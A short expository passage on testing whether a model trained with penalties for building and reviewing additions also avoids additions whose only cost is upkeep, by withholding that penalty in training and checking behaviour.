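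A developer can test for this by leaving one kind of penalty out of training. The developer might train the model with penalties for the effort of building and reviewing additions, then give it tasks in which only upkeep makes an addition a bad choice. If the model still builds the addition, it has learned only those particular penalties, and the developer will need to train it on each new kind or set a firm limit in the harness.
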